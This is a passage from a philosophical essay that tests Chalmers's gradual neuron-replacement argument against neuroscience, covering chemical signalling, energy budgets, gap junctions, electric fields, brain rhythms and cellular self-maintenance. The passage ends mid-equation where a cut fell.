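Chalmers's first chip has transducers for chemical signals, but they might not be able to handle all of them. Replacing the nitric oxide signaling in the example doesn't seem to require violating the laws of nature. A molecule of the gas has the same effect whether an enzyme or a pipette released it, and the measurements in rat cortex used artificial equipment both to release the gas and to detect it. That equipment is enormous compared with a neuron. Even a billionth of a liter of solution would fill a space that holds about 50 neurons. Limits on space and energy might prevent smaller equipment from doing the job, but the chemistry itself doesn't rule it out.

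For most transmitters, the cell membrane is a natural place for the transducers because the molecules bind there. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane, so the chip would also need the right physical properties throughout. A porous chip with a catalyst that uses up nitric oxide could perhaps have these properties. It would be stranger than the device Chalmers describes, but it would still be an artificial neuron.

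Chalmers would replace glia too if they matter to the processing. His argument allows this, since the components don't have to be neurons, but it makes the series harder to carry out. Cao notes that neurons can't survive without glia, inside or outside the brain. If chips replace the astrocytes while some neurons are still alive, those chips have to keep the neurons alive as well as supply the signals. If the astrocytes are replaced last, every artificial neuron has to exchange chemical signals with them until then.

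Chalmers also lets neighboring chips replace chemical signals with a digital connection. This works well for an ordinary synapse, which connects one particular cell with another. It can also work for a diffusing signal if every cell the signal reaches is artificial, because programmers can calculate how the chemical would spread and give each chip the result as a number. The simple networks in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation* already simulate such a signal, though they weren't designed to match a living brain.

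The difficulty is with brains that are only partly artificial, where chemistry has to remain at what Chalmers calls the "periphery" of a group of chips. For a synapse, the periphery is the surface where chips meet living cells, but for a signal like nitric oxide that travels 92 micrometers, it is a layer 92 micrometers thick. If chips replaced every neuron in a ball of cortex with a radius of one millimeter, about a quarter of the chips would be close enough to the edge for their nitric oxide to reach the neurons outside. In a ball with a radius of 0.2 millimeters, 84 percent would be.

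Blood vessels make this worse. *The Unexpected Role of the Endothelial Nitric Oxide Synthase* lists neurons, astrocytes, and the cells that line and surround blood vessels among the targets of nitric oxide. The gas makes vessels widen. Capillaries run all through the cortex, typically a few tens of micrometers apart, so if Chalmers replaces the neurons and glia but leaves the vessels, almost every chip would still be close enough to living cells to need chemical signaling. But taking away the vessels would change how far nitric oxide from the remaining neurons spreads, because hemoglobin in the blood quickly removes the gas.

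So dropping the chemistry between neighboring chips, as Chalmers describes it, doesn't work for a signal like nitric oxide, but he could change the proposal. A vessel cell responds to the concentration of gas that reaches it, whichever neuron the gas came from. A few emitters beside each vessel could therefore use data from the chips to release what all the nearby neurons would have contributed. Other devices could remove gas at the rate that living tissue would have. The chips themselves would then need no nitric oxide, and the surviving cells would receive the same concentration of gas as if the neurons were still there.

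This repair seems sound, but it takes the argument some way from the picture of a neuron and its chip as interchangeable units. The chips, emitters and absorbers together do what the group of neurons did, but a single chip no longer does what its neuron did. Someone also has to use the activity of perhaps a hundred or more chips to work out how much gas each emitter should release. Functional organization survives if we treat the gas concentration at each place as the state of a further component, with its own rules for how it depends on the cells around it.

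The same problem arises with chemicals made outside the brain. Mandelbaum points out that steroids from the adrenal glands and sex organs travel in the blood and affect behavior. If Robot keeps a living body, its transducers must detect those hormones and release the ones the brain normally sends out. If the body is artificial too, data can replace the hormones. Both versions are compatible with Chalmers's final case, in which the brain has no essential biochemistry of its own.

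### Is a wiring diagram enough?

Mandelbaum's argument is directed at whole brain emulation, the plan to copy a mind by building a software model of a brain. Mandelbaum argues that a connectome, a map of which neurons connect with which, would not contain enough information for this, though some supporters hope it would. The map omits serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many peptides, some of which can change the basic properties of a neuron. For example, a modulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Two cells with identical connections may then respond differently to the same input because their internal states differ.

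Drugs offer more familiar evidence. They can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, and Mandelbaum notes that even some of the best-known supporters of connectomics accept that this probably happens without any change in the wiring. Calm and excitement are psychological states, so the wiring alone doesn't determine a person's psychological states.

Mandelbaum concludes that a functionalist may have to become a "subneural functionalist", someone who thinks the relevant functional organization lies below the level of whole neurons, perhaps in their biochemistry. The alternative, he says, is to accept a biological theory on which consciousness depends on our particular kind of neural hardware.

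This doesn't refute Chalmers, because he isn't committed to wiring diagrams. A chip with a neuron's local function must respond to dopamine as the neuron did, and switch from steady firing to bursts when the neuron would have. Chalmers can also keep whole neurons as his components, if each has enough internal states to cover these changes. Mandelbaum's evidence does show that nobody could work out what the chips should do from a map of connections. It also makes it less obvious that "the neural level", which Chalmers thinks probably suffices, is coarse and simple.

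### Signals and upkeep

One might object that this exaggerates how much of a neuron's chemistry matters. Much of a cell's activity keeps it alive, and a chip doesn't have to repair membranes or make proteins for its own use. A reader's comment on *Is the mind a program?*, headed *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, suggests that leaving ATP out of a simulation might only remove a source of error. The brain may have enough redundancy to compute much the same functions when a few neurons fire differently. And if ATP is useful for computation, a little extra code might replace it.

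This is a fair warning against assuming that every molecule matters. Chalmers's definition of a fine enough grain supports it, since it leaves out details that make no difference to how a person is disposed to behave. A molecule that could affect a neuron may also make no difference to what the brain does, and the way to find out is to change it and see what happens. Researchers have done this for several of the processes above and found effects, so these processes can't all be upkeep. Modulators change how neurons fire, nitric oxide is involved in how experience alters the cortex, and astrocytes control some behavior in flies.

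Some molecules both carry signals and help maintain cells, so it is hard to reproduce one role without the other. Nitric oxide activates its main receptor at around 10 nanomolar. Santos and colleagues report that at around 120 nanomolar it halves the activity of an enzyme that cells need to use oxygen. An artificial neuron that released too much nitric oxide could therefore interfere with its neighbors' energy supply as well as send them the wrong signal.

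The comment is also about simulating a brain in software, where there are no living cells to maintain. Robot could likewise do without most of the brain's upkeep, because nothing in its head would need oxygen or nutrients. But Joe still has living neurons, and the parts around them have to keep those cells healthy as well as send them the right signals. So even if most molecular detail turns out to be upkeep, the intermediate systems that the argument depends on have to keep much of it.

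## Could an artificial neuron work within the brain's limits of space, time and energy?

An artificial neuron might work on a laboratory bench but be impossible inside a brain. Block doubted that chips could keep pace with neurons in so little space. One reason was that some transmitters seep slowly. Another, in the passage Godfrey-Smith quotes, was the gap junction, a direct channel between two neurons that lets many kinds of molecules through. A chip with gap junctions would have to supply those molecules and take in the ones that arrive, as fast as the old cell did and in the same space.

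In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers considers a version of this objection about the interface between chips and living tissue. An opponent could say that Robot is possible but that the brains in between have no room for the transducers and effectors. Chalmers replies that a chip needs only a small reservoir of chemicals, because the argument requires "isomorphism for a few seconds". He adds that we could always imagine the system enlarged. Chips could also sit outside the head and connect to the body by radio, the same kind of link he gives to people who stand in for neurons.

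### What it costs to simulate a cell

One way to build the chip is to have it simulate what goes on inside the neuron. Molecular dynamics, for example, simulates molecules by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom a tiny distance, and repeating. In a note to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao points out how much computing this method takes to simulate two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. She argues that enough differences of this size could make some simulations "nomologically impossible in the time and space available".

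A rough calculation supports her. Each step in such a simulation typically covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one second takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. A cell body of 1,000 cubic micrometers contains about 10¹⁴ atoms if we treat it as water, so each simulated second requires 5 × 10²⁸ updates of single atoms. Efficient supercomputers perform roughly 50 billion arithmetic operations per joule. If each update takes 100 operations, a computer that efficient would need 10²⁰ watts to keep up with the cell, several hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

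Better hardware would use less energy, but there is a physical limit. Under Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A computer that erased only one bit per atom per step would still need about 150 megawatts to simulate one neuron. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could avoid this limit, but it would still have to finish each step in two femtoseconds. Light travels only 0.6 micrometers in that time, and the fastest transistors take more than a hundred times as long to switch once.

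So no digital computer of a familiar kind could simulate a neuron atom by atom in real time. But a chip may not need to, because it only has to match the neuron's effects on its surroundings, and it can use shortcuts to do so. For example, the diffusion equation for nitric oxide replaces the random motion of millions of molecules with one line of arithmetic. Cao compares the problem to "quantum supremacy", the ability of a quantum computer to finish calculations that would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. The comparison holds only if something in a neuron's outward behavior depends on molecular detail that no shortcut can capture, and Cao gives no example of this in her note.

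The living neuron also shows that the laws of nature allow *some* device to do everything a neuron does, in the same space and at the same speed. It is still uncertain whether a device made of other materials could do it.

### The energy budget

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons, an average of about 0.23 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) per neuron. This average includes the energy that glia use. Most of the neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, so a large neuron in the cortex uses more than the average.

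In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard gives power figures for two kinds of hardware. IBM's TrueNorth, a neuromorphic (brain-like) chip described by its designers in 2015, runs a million simple neuron-like units on 70 milliwatts. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that a neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers. The last row of the table is a rough estimate for a more detailed model, which divides each neuron into 1,000 segments and calculates the electrical activity in each. The estimate assumes a million operations per second for each segment and, again, 50 billion operations per joule.

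| Hardware | Power per neuron | Compared with a living neuron | Power for 86 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living brain | 0.23 nanowatts | 1 | 20 watts |
| TrueNorth | 70 nanowatts | 300 times | 6,000 watts |
| Conventional computers, simple units | 6 milliwatts | 25 million times | 0.5 gigawatts |
| Conventional computers, detailed electrical model | 20 milliwatts | 86 million times | 1.7 gigawatts |

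The comparison makes TrueNorth look better than it should, because its units do little more than add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. None of the artificial systems in the table releases or detects chemicals.

These figures don't rule out replacing a single neuron, since an extra 70 nanowatts would hardly affect a brain, but heat limits how many neurons could be replaced. If the blood could carry away two extra watts, surgeons could install about 29 million units as efficient as TrueNorth's, enough to replace 0.03 percent of the brain's neurons. If they replaced every neuron and left the units in the skull, the units would produce 6,000 watts, which would heat 1.4 kilograms of tissue by more than one degree Celsius per second. Neurons behave differently when they are warmer, so the chips in a half-replaced brain would change their living neighbors in a way that the old neurons didn't.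 A chip that has the right local function when it is the only one could therefore lose it once a billion are installed.

### Thagard's argument

Thagard uses energy to argue more generally against substrate independence, the view that thinking doesn't depend on any particular kind of physical material. He argues that information processing in the real world depends on energy and that energy depends on materials, so information processing depends on materials too. By "depends" he means that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because if A depends on B in this sense and B depends on C, A may not depend on C. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

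Thagard uses gradual replacement as one of his examples. Chips are much larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, work on a different timescale, and run on electricity instead of glucose. Thagard compares them with artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in a person in 1982, but decades later artificial hearts are still only temporary replacements because of problems with immune rejection, durability and power supply.

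This is good evidence that replacing neurons would be very hard, but it doesn't show that a replacement would have a different functional organization. Two computers can run the same program, step for step, while one uses ten times as much power. High energy use may explain why evolution never produced a silicon brain, and it may mean that nobody ever builds one, but the principle of organizational invariance is about what such a brain would experience if it had our organization. In a passage quoted in Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"), Thagard allows that some future computer simulations might be conscious, though he finds it equally plausible that they won't be.

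Energy matters more for a partly living brain like Joe's. Heat from the chips reaches his remaining neurons, which also get more oxygen and glucose because the chips don't use any, as the old cells did. These effects belong to a part's local function as much as its electrical signals do. A designer would have to cancel them, for example by cooling the chips or putting most of the hardware outside the skull.

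### Enlarging the brain

Chalmers suggests imagining the system enlarged, which would give the hardware more room. This works well for a brain that is already all silicon, because a digital signal can travel a longer wire and still arrive intact. Chalmers uses enlargement this way to get from Robot to a population of people. He expands the silicon system until it covers many square miles, slows it down, and has people replace the chips one at a time.

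Living tissue doesn't scale up like this. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so in a brain ten times as long, wide and high, every diffusing signal would take a hundred times as long to reach the corresponding place. Nitric oxide, which typically spreads 92 micrometers in one half-life, would take a hundred half-lives to spread the corresponding 920, so practically none of it would arrive. The cells would also have a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface for taking in oxygen.

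These limits follow from geometry and the laws of diffusion. One could avoid them by slowing every other process in the cells to match, but that would change the chemistry. So enlargement fails for the partly living brains, which are short of room, although it works for Robot, which already has enough. A designer could enlarge only the chips, but then most of each chip would have to sit outside the head.

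### Computing at a distance

In a later discussion of uploading (copying a mind into a computer) that Thagard quotes, Chalmers allows that a brain component could be replaced by a process in a computer elsewhere that exchanges signals with the brain.

The computer that does an artificial neuron's calculations could be outside the brain without adding much delay. Light travels a kilometer and back in about 6.7 microseconds. A chemical synapse takes roughly half a millisecond or more to pass on a signal, about 75 times as long. A computer in a building a kilometer away could therefore receive a neuron's inputs, calculate its response and send back instructions in time, if the calculation was fast enough. The building could have its own power station and cooling system. Putting the computer there wouldn't change the functional organization, which doesn't specify where the components are.

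Radio would be a poor way to connect so many neurons. If each neuron needed only 1,000 bits per second, enough to report whether it spiked in each millisecond, 86 billion neurons would need 86 trillion bits per second. A radio band one gigahertz wide carries perhaps 10 billion bits per second at one location, a limit set by information theory as well as by the quality of the equipment. A small bundle of optical fibers could carry all the neurons' data. Connecting those fibers to billions of cells would be a huge engineering problem, but it doesn't seem physically impossible.

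But wherever the computer is, transmitter still has to appear at the right synapse, and something there has to detect the molecules that arrive.

### Room at the synapse

Cortex contains very roughly a billion synapses per cubic millimeter, or one per cubic micrometer. That cubic micrometer has to hold the ending that sends the signal, the part of the other cell that receives it, and a share of everything else in the tissue.

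The reservoir of transmitter fits easily. If a neuron fires five times a second for ten seconds, and each ending releases one packet of transmitter per spike, each ending needs 50 packets. A packet is a sphere about 40 nanometers across, so 50 of them take up less than two thousandths of a cubic micrometer. Living endings commonly store more than 50, so the artificial part could store transmitter the same way. Chalmers is right that storage isn't the obstacle, at least for ordinary transmitters.

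The rest of the equipment is harder to fit in. Advanced chips have around 200 transistors per square micrometer, enough to switch a release mechanism on and off but far too few to simulate a neuron. With the heavy computing done elsewhere, an ending may need only a few transistors, but it also needs a valve, sensors for several kinds of molecule, and some way to clear away used transmitter. Proteins a few nanometers across do these jobs in living cells, so the laws of nature allow machinery of this size. Whether anyone could make it from non-biological materials is an open engineering question, and the answer might also depend on the laws of chemistry.

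Connecting the endings is easier in principle, because a thin wire could replace the neuron's output fiber. A spike travels along a thin fiber at about a meter per second, far slower than a signal in a wire, so the artificial neuron would tend to deliver its signals too early and would have to delay each one by the right amount. Timing matters because, as Cao notes, the function of many mental states depends on how fast they respond and on when they occur relative to other processes.

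### Is a few seconds enough?

A few seconds is long enough for Joe to look at a player's uniform, judge that it is bright red and say so. If his experience has faded by then, he is already wrong about what he is experiencing. A short run also makes the engineering much easier, because the reservoirs can be small, the parts don't have to last, and the tissue has less time to heat up. Even the artificial heart looks much better by this standard, since its main problems take much longer to develop.

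But each chip has to start in the state that its neuron had reached. In his switch argument, Chalmers suggests keeping the transducers of both circuits attached the whole time, so that the silicon circuit follows the neural one until someone flips the switch. This could solve the problem, but for a while the tissue would have to hold both the neuron and at least the sensors of its replacement. The installation would also take far longer than a few seconds, and the surviving cells have to get through it unharmed.

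A short run also raises a problem about isomorphism, because Chalmers's isomorphs must share their dispositions to behave. Someone watching a basketball game is disposed to keep talking about it for the next hour and to remember it the next day. If Joe's chips run out of transmitter after ten seconds, he has neither disposition, even while he still behaves normally, so strictly speaking he is not a functional isomorph of the original person.

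Chalmers could answer that only dispositions that can show themselves within those few seconds matter. That is plausible in ordinary cases, since a person who will have a massive stroke in one minute presumably sees red now as vividly as anyone else. But this answer makes the principle of organizational invariance stronger, because systems that match for only a few seconds would now count as isomorphs. An opponent who thinks that experience depends on slower processes, such as the way a cell maintains or rebuilds itself over minutes or hours, has no reason to accept the stronger version without further argument.

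## Can a brain be divided into parts that are replaceable one at a time?

Chalmers imagines replacing neurons one at a time, so the brain must be divisible into parts that can be replaced that way. His argument assumes that a neuron affects the rest of the brain only through a set of channels at its boundary, such as the transmitter it releases. If an artificial part matches the neuron on every channel, nothing else in the brain should change.

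The reasoning is simple. Let *x* be the state of the neuron, *y* the state of everything else, and *u* whatever the neuron sends out. The rest of the brain then changes according to

change in *y* = *G*(*y*, *u*)

The neuron's state *x* doesn't appear on the right-hand side because it affects the rest of the brain only through *u*. If a chip starts in a suitable state and always responds to *y* with the same *u* as the neuron, then *y* evolves as it would have with the neuron, even if the chip's internal state is nothing like *x*.

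Whether the equation is true depends on what *u* includes. If *u* includes only spikes and transmitter, the equation is false, because neurons also affect each other in other ways. If *u* includes every physical effect a neuron has on anything outside it, the equation is true almost by definition, but nobody knows how many such effects there are or whether one non-biological part could produce them all.

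In a note to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's term "interface determinism" for the general assumption that only what crosses the boundary between a system and its environment matters in analyzing the system. Wimsatt regards this assumption as a shortcut that makes complex systems easier to study but leads to predictable mistakes.

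One such mistake is to expect a part to behave the same alone as it does in place. Cao points out that neurons growing in a dish have unusual combinations of receptors, because they receive different growth factors than they would in a brain. Neurons in slices of brain tissue are also much more likely to oscillate than neurons in a living animal. A list of channels compiled from isolated cells would therefore contain some errors.

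The boundary of a replaceable part is also unclear. Cao notes that the relevant unit may be smaller than a neuron. A single dendrite, one of a neuron's input branches, can produce local spikes and release transmitter while rarely affecting the rest of the cell. This is less of a problem for Chalmers than connections that extend beyond the neuron, because a chip that replaces a whole neuron can have separate parts for the neuron's branches.

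### Gap junctions

Block's example is the gap junction, a channel that connects two cells. Each cell contributes half of the channel, a ring of proteins in its own membrane, and the two halves join to form a pore. Charged atoms and some small molecules, including second messengers, can pass through the pore, but proteins are too big. In the mammalian cortex, gap junctions mostly connect inhibitory neurons with one another and astrocytes with one another.

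Unlike an ordinary chemical synapse, a gap junction lets current flow in both directions whenever the two cells differ in voltage. The current is

*I* = *g*(*V*₁ − *V*₂)

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the cells' voltages and *g* is the conductance of the junction, a measure of how easily current passes. Suppose the junction has a conductance of 0.5 nanosiemens and each cell's membrane leaks current with a conductance of 5 nanosiemens. A steady change of 10 millivolts in one cell then changes the other by 10 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 0.9 millivolts.

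The second cell also drains current from the first. If a chip replaced the second cell and measured the first cell's voltage without drawing current, the first cell would respond about 9 percent more strongly to the same input. An electronic circuit can easily draw the right current, but a designer who thought of neurons as sending messages might not realize it had to.

The molecules are harder to handle. Behind each junction, the chip would need a small chamber of fluid containing everything that can pass through, at concentrations that change as they did in the old cell. The chamber would also need a half-channel that locks onto the neighboring cell's half. The natural proteins fit, but it is unclear whether anything else would. A chip with those proteins in a membrane, and something like a cell's interior behind them, is already partly a cell.

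Some nervous systems aren't made entirely of separate cells. Godfrey-Smith cites Burkhardt and colleagues' 2023 study of a comb jelly, a marine animal whose nerve net is partly a syncytium, meaning that one continuous membrane encloses what would otherwise be many neurons. Nobody could replace that net neuron by neuron. Human brains aren't built like this, but invariance is supposed to hold for every conscious system. If such an animal has experiences, the argument would have to divide its nervous system in some other way.

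### Electric fields

Neurons can also affect each other without any channel between them. Currents flowing in and out of a neuron pass through the salty fluid around it and create an electric field there. The field makes the fluid slightly more positive at one end of a nearby cell than at the other, which raises the voltage across the cell's membrane in some places and lowers it in others. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. According to *Neuron matters*, the first clear evidence came from the Mauthner cell, a very large neuron in the goldfish.

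In the cortex the effect is weak. Voltages in the fluid are around 100 microvolts, and according to *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays*, researchers often consider the voltages' influence on neural computation negligible.

An experiment by Anastassiou and colleagues, summarized in *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, suggests otherwise. They used electrodes to apply electric fields to large neurons in slices of rat cortex and record the responses. The fields changed the cells' voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts when the cells weren't firing. But when the cells were firing, their spikes tended to synchronize with the field, especially if it fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

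Such a small push can matter when a neuron is already about to fire. If its voltage is rising toward the threshold by 0.2 millivolts per millisecond, an extra 0.5 millivolts brings the spike forward by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 milliseconds. *The goo that binds us* cites detailed models in which fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimeter shift spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds, and measurements of fields of 1 to 10 millivolts per millimeter in living brains. That paper defends a theory in which fields play a central role in the mind, so its selection of evidence may favor that theory. The slice experiment shows that fields can affect spike timing, but not how much an intact brain relies on them.

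One neuron contributes little to the total. A current *I* from a single point produces a voltage of *I* / (4πσ*r*) at distance *r*, where σ is the conductivity of the surroundings. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* uses a default σ of 0.3 siemens per meter in its simulations. At that value, a current of one nanoampere produces about 5 microvolts 50 micrometers away. The actual voltage is usually lower, because current that leaves a neuron in one place enters it in another and the effects partly cancel.

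Chalmers's first chip could therefore probably ignore the field without anyone noticing. But if every chip ignored it, the field in a region would disappear after enough replacements, and the surviving neurons there would fire at slightly different times. Testing each chip separately might never reveal the problem.

The best reply is that the field is one more output for the replacement to reproduce. Voltages from different sources in the fluid add up, so a chip with electrodes along the outline of the old cell could send the same currents into the fluid and contribute the same share of the field. The neurons Anastassiou studied responded to fields that came partly from electrodes, which suggests a neuron doesn't respond differently depending on what produced the field.

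The shape of the chip would matter, though. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* reports measurements of the brief electric field that appears when a spike reaches the end of an output fiber and dies out. In the paper's model, this field can excite or inhibit the target cell, depending on the position and shape of the two cells. An artificial ending that released the right transmitter but had the wrong shape could therefore have the wrong electrical effect. Early experiments also showed that spikes in parallel output fibers can slow each other down and synchronize if the surrounding fluid conducts poorly. A plain wire in place of one of these fibers would not reproduce this effect.

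An artificial neuron would have to sense the electric field as well as contribute to it. Shifman and Lewis (2018), in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics*, point out that modelers usually simulate the neurons first and calculate the field afterward. That doesn't work when the field changes the activity that produces it. The artificial neuron would be part of this feedback loop, so it would have to respond while the field was changing.

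Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, argues that no artificial neuron could reproduce the brain's full causal behavior, because electric fields act almost instantly and a different substrate would be too slow. He compares this to a laser beam, since only an actual laser beam can do everything a laser beam does. But an artificial neuron can use an actual electric field. Its chip only has to calculate its own currents, and their field combines physically with the fields of other neurons without further calculation or delay. The chip doesn't have to match the speed of light either, since neurons take a good fraction of a millisecond to respond to a change in voltage.

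In a comment on the essay, Mitchell Porter replies more generally that such processes may require a finer-grained emulator but don't challenge the computational theory of mind. Parra answers that if consciousness is itself a kind of substrate, no emulation that leaves out finer levels of detail will have it. He suspects that the fundamental fields of physics are fields of experience. If so, Robot, with digital links in place of the brain's fields, might well have different experiences or none. That would be a reason to reject invariance, but it wouldn't suggest that nobody could build the chips.

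### Brain rhythms

When many neurons' membrane currents rise and fall together, they produce the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. The effect is strongest where cells line up. *Astroglial Isopotentiality and Calcium-Associated Biomagnetic Field Effects on Cortical Neuronal Coupling* describes how this happens in the cortex and hippocampus but calls the effects of the resulting fields on neighboring cells feeble.

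Godfrey-Smith thinks these rhythms may be important for experience. He proposes that nervous systems combine signaling between particular cells, through synapses, with large-scale patterns of activity that depend partly on movements of charged atoms too weak to cause a spike. He conjectures that this combination is central to the biology of felt experience. It might explain why an experience at any moment is a single whole in which sights, bodily feelings and mood affect one another, since anything that disturbs a large-scale pattern affects all of it.

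Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from a study by Grabowska and colleagues (2020), in which fruit flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. Each flicker left a trace in the fly's brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object the fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the larger object's flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain, so that the fly associated the smaller object with reward. Afterward the fly was more likely to attend to the smaller object, and the trace of that object's flicker became synchronized with the brain's own faster rhythm of about 20 to 30 cycles per second.

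This is good evidence that the rhythm accompanies attention in flies, but weaker evidence that the rhythm does anything, because the researchers manipulated reward and not the rhythm itself. Synapses might have shifted the fly's attention and changed the rhythm as a side effect. There is also a difficulty with flicker from electric lights, which people are constantly exposed to and which might disturb their brain rhythms. Block asked Godfrey-Smith why flicker doesn't have more obvious effects on experience if the rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

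The rhythm consists of what the cells do together, so even if it matters, it is not an extra part that would remain after all the cells were replaced. If every chip sends the right currents into the fluid at the right times, the rhythm continues. Chips that only copied spikes would probably lose or distort it.

The rhythm becomes a more serious problem when Chalmers replaces the signals between neighboring chips with digital ones. The numbers inside the chips could still rise and fall 20 times a second without any current flowing between the chips. Chalmers would consider this enough as long as the numbers affected one another in the same pattern. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system would need something physically like the brain's large-scale activity, not just a model of it, though he allows that people might be able to build one. Chalmers could keep real currents in every chip until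 the last neuron was gone, but his opponent would then expect the experience to fade when someone switched the currents off.

### Replacing blocks of cells

Another reply is to replace many cells at once, so that the replacement doesn't have to match the gap junctions between them. This works best if the brain is what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them.

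A simple model shows how much this could help. In it, cells form a cubic grid, and each has gap junctions to its six nearest neighbors. A cube of *n* × *n* × *n* cells has 6*n*² junctions across its surface and 3*n*²(*n* − 1) inside, so the share of its junctions that cross the surface is 2 / (*n* + 1). The last column of the table gives the number of replacements for a brain of 86 billion neurons, not counting glia.

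| Cells per block | Junctions across the surface | Share of all the block's junctions | Replacements needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 100 percent | 86 billion |
| 1,000 | 600 | 18 percent | 86 million |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 2 percent | 86,000 |

Replacing blocks this small doesn't weaken the fading argument the way replacing a quarter of the brain at once would. Even a million cells are only about a thousandth of one percent of the brain's neurons, so it would still be very odd if replacing one such block ended a whole field of experience.

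But the block's remaining surface still needs 60,000 working gap junctions with living cells, each with its half-channel and its supply of molecules. Larger blocks reduce the number of difficult connections per cell but don't make any single connection easier. Only clean divisions between groups of cells would do that, and Wimsatt doubts that the brain has many. In a passage that Cao quotes, he calls the neurophysiological realm mostly a "thicket", where no scale is clearly the right one for dividing things up.

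Replacing neurons in blocks does make their electric fields easier to reproduce. A designer could place electrodes around the edge of a block to create the field its neurons would have produced outside it, much as shared emitters could supply nitric oxide.

### Cells that rebuild themselves

Living cells also maintain and rebuild themselves, which no ordinary chip does. In *The Cyborg Myth*, a talk given in Vienna, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2026) compares neuron replacement with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one as they rotted. He thinks the comparison fails because "cells are not planks". A plank is a fixed object with a definite job, whereas a cell changes what it does according to its history and surroundings, so nobody could list all its functions in advance or ever be sure that a replacement had them all.

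Jaeger bases this on a model of the cell by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. Enzymes, which are folded proteins, enable the cell to make new protein chains. The chains can fold properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right acidity and concentrations. Other folded proteins, in the cell's membrane, maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process therefore depends on something the others produce. The cell needs food from outside but makes the machinery that keeps it going, whereas people have to build a computer's hardware and supply its rules. He concludes that machine parts can't have the functions of living cells.

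Part of Jaeger's objection doesn't apply to Chalmers's argument. Jaeger says the argument presupposes that neurons communicate only through spikes, but Chalmers's chips have transducers for chemicals, and he requires them to reproduce the neuron's whole local function. A part could also match a neuron even if nobody could confirm it, so the worry that we could never be sure of a match doesn't rule one out. Chalmers needs a match only for the situations that could arise during the experiment, not for everything the cell might do in a lifetime. Jaeger's stronger claim is that a cell has no definite set of possible states. If that is true even over a few seconds, it is hard to say what a perfect match would be. But his model is about how cells sustain themselves, and it doesn't show that their behavior is that open-ended over a few seconds.

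Jaeger also objects that the Athenians could repair their ship on land, whereas any interruption of a living system's functions would be lethal. But the brain's electrical activity can stop without killing the patient. Surgeons operating on the aorta sometimes cool a patient to around 18°C, until this activity stops, and then halt the circulation for perhaps half an hour. Patients often recover with their memories intact. This pauses the network but not the cells, which stay alive throughout. Such a pause might even help Chalmers, because a chip installed during it would have to match only what lasts through it, such as the strength of synapses, and not the neuron's activity at one instant.

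Jaeger's point about self-maintenance is harder to answer. A technician could repair or replace a chip that can't rebuild itself, but living cells also maintain one another. Cao mentions that glia help regulate neurons' activity by releasing a growth factor. Such substances could be supplied from outside, as laboratories do to keep neurons alive in dishes, but neurons kept this way develop unusual receptors. Keeping the surviving cells normal would require the right substances in the right places, in amounts that depend on what the cells are doing. Like fields and gases, these substances are further inputs and outputs, and Jaeger's argument doesn't show that an artificial source couldn't provide them.

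Neurons replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, yet people keep their memories and habits for decades. In a passage that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compares this with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while air moves through it. This turnover suggests that a brain can keep its organization while its material changes. It doesn't show that a different kind of material would work, because the cell replaces each protein with another of the same kind.

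An opponent could say that self-maintenance is part of functional organization, so a chip that doesn't build itself can't be an isomorph of a neuron, however well it imitates one from the outside. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* likewise argues that a functionalist can reject familiar claims about multiple realizability. Chalmers would reply that only a neuron's interactions with other neurons matter, because they determine a person's behavior. His opponent would want functional organization described at a finer grain, so that the artificial part would have to make its own enzymes, or something like them, and maintain its own membrane.

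Jaeger thinks there may be minds based on "utterly alien chemistries" instead of carbon and water, though probably not on the metals and silicates of present technology. A self-building part with an alien chemistry might pass his test and count as non-biological in the sense that no known organism contains it. But it would be a kind of cell, so a series that used such parts would end with a brain of unfamiliar cells, not with Chalmers's silicon Robot.

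## How exact must the match be when neurons are continuous and noisy?

An artificial neuron that handled every chemical, current and field would still have to get the amounts and the timing right. Chalmers asks for "precisely" the same local function, which a digital chip seems unable to provide, because the voltage across a neuron's membrane and the concentrations inside the cell vary smoothly, while the chip moves in steps between a finite number of states.

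### Smooth voltages in digital steps

A very simple model neuron shows what the chip would have to approximate. It comes from Brian 2's *Example* of unreliable spike timing (Brian 2 is a program for simulating neurons). The model has one variable, *x*, which represents the membrane voltage. It is 0 just after a spike, and the neuron fires again when it reaches 1. A constant input current pushes *x* toward 1.1. Without noise, the equation is

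d*x*/d*t* = (1.1 − *x*) / τ, with τ = 20 milliseconds

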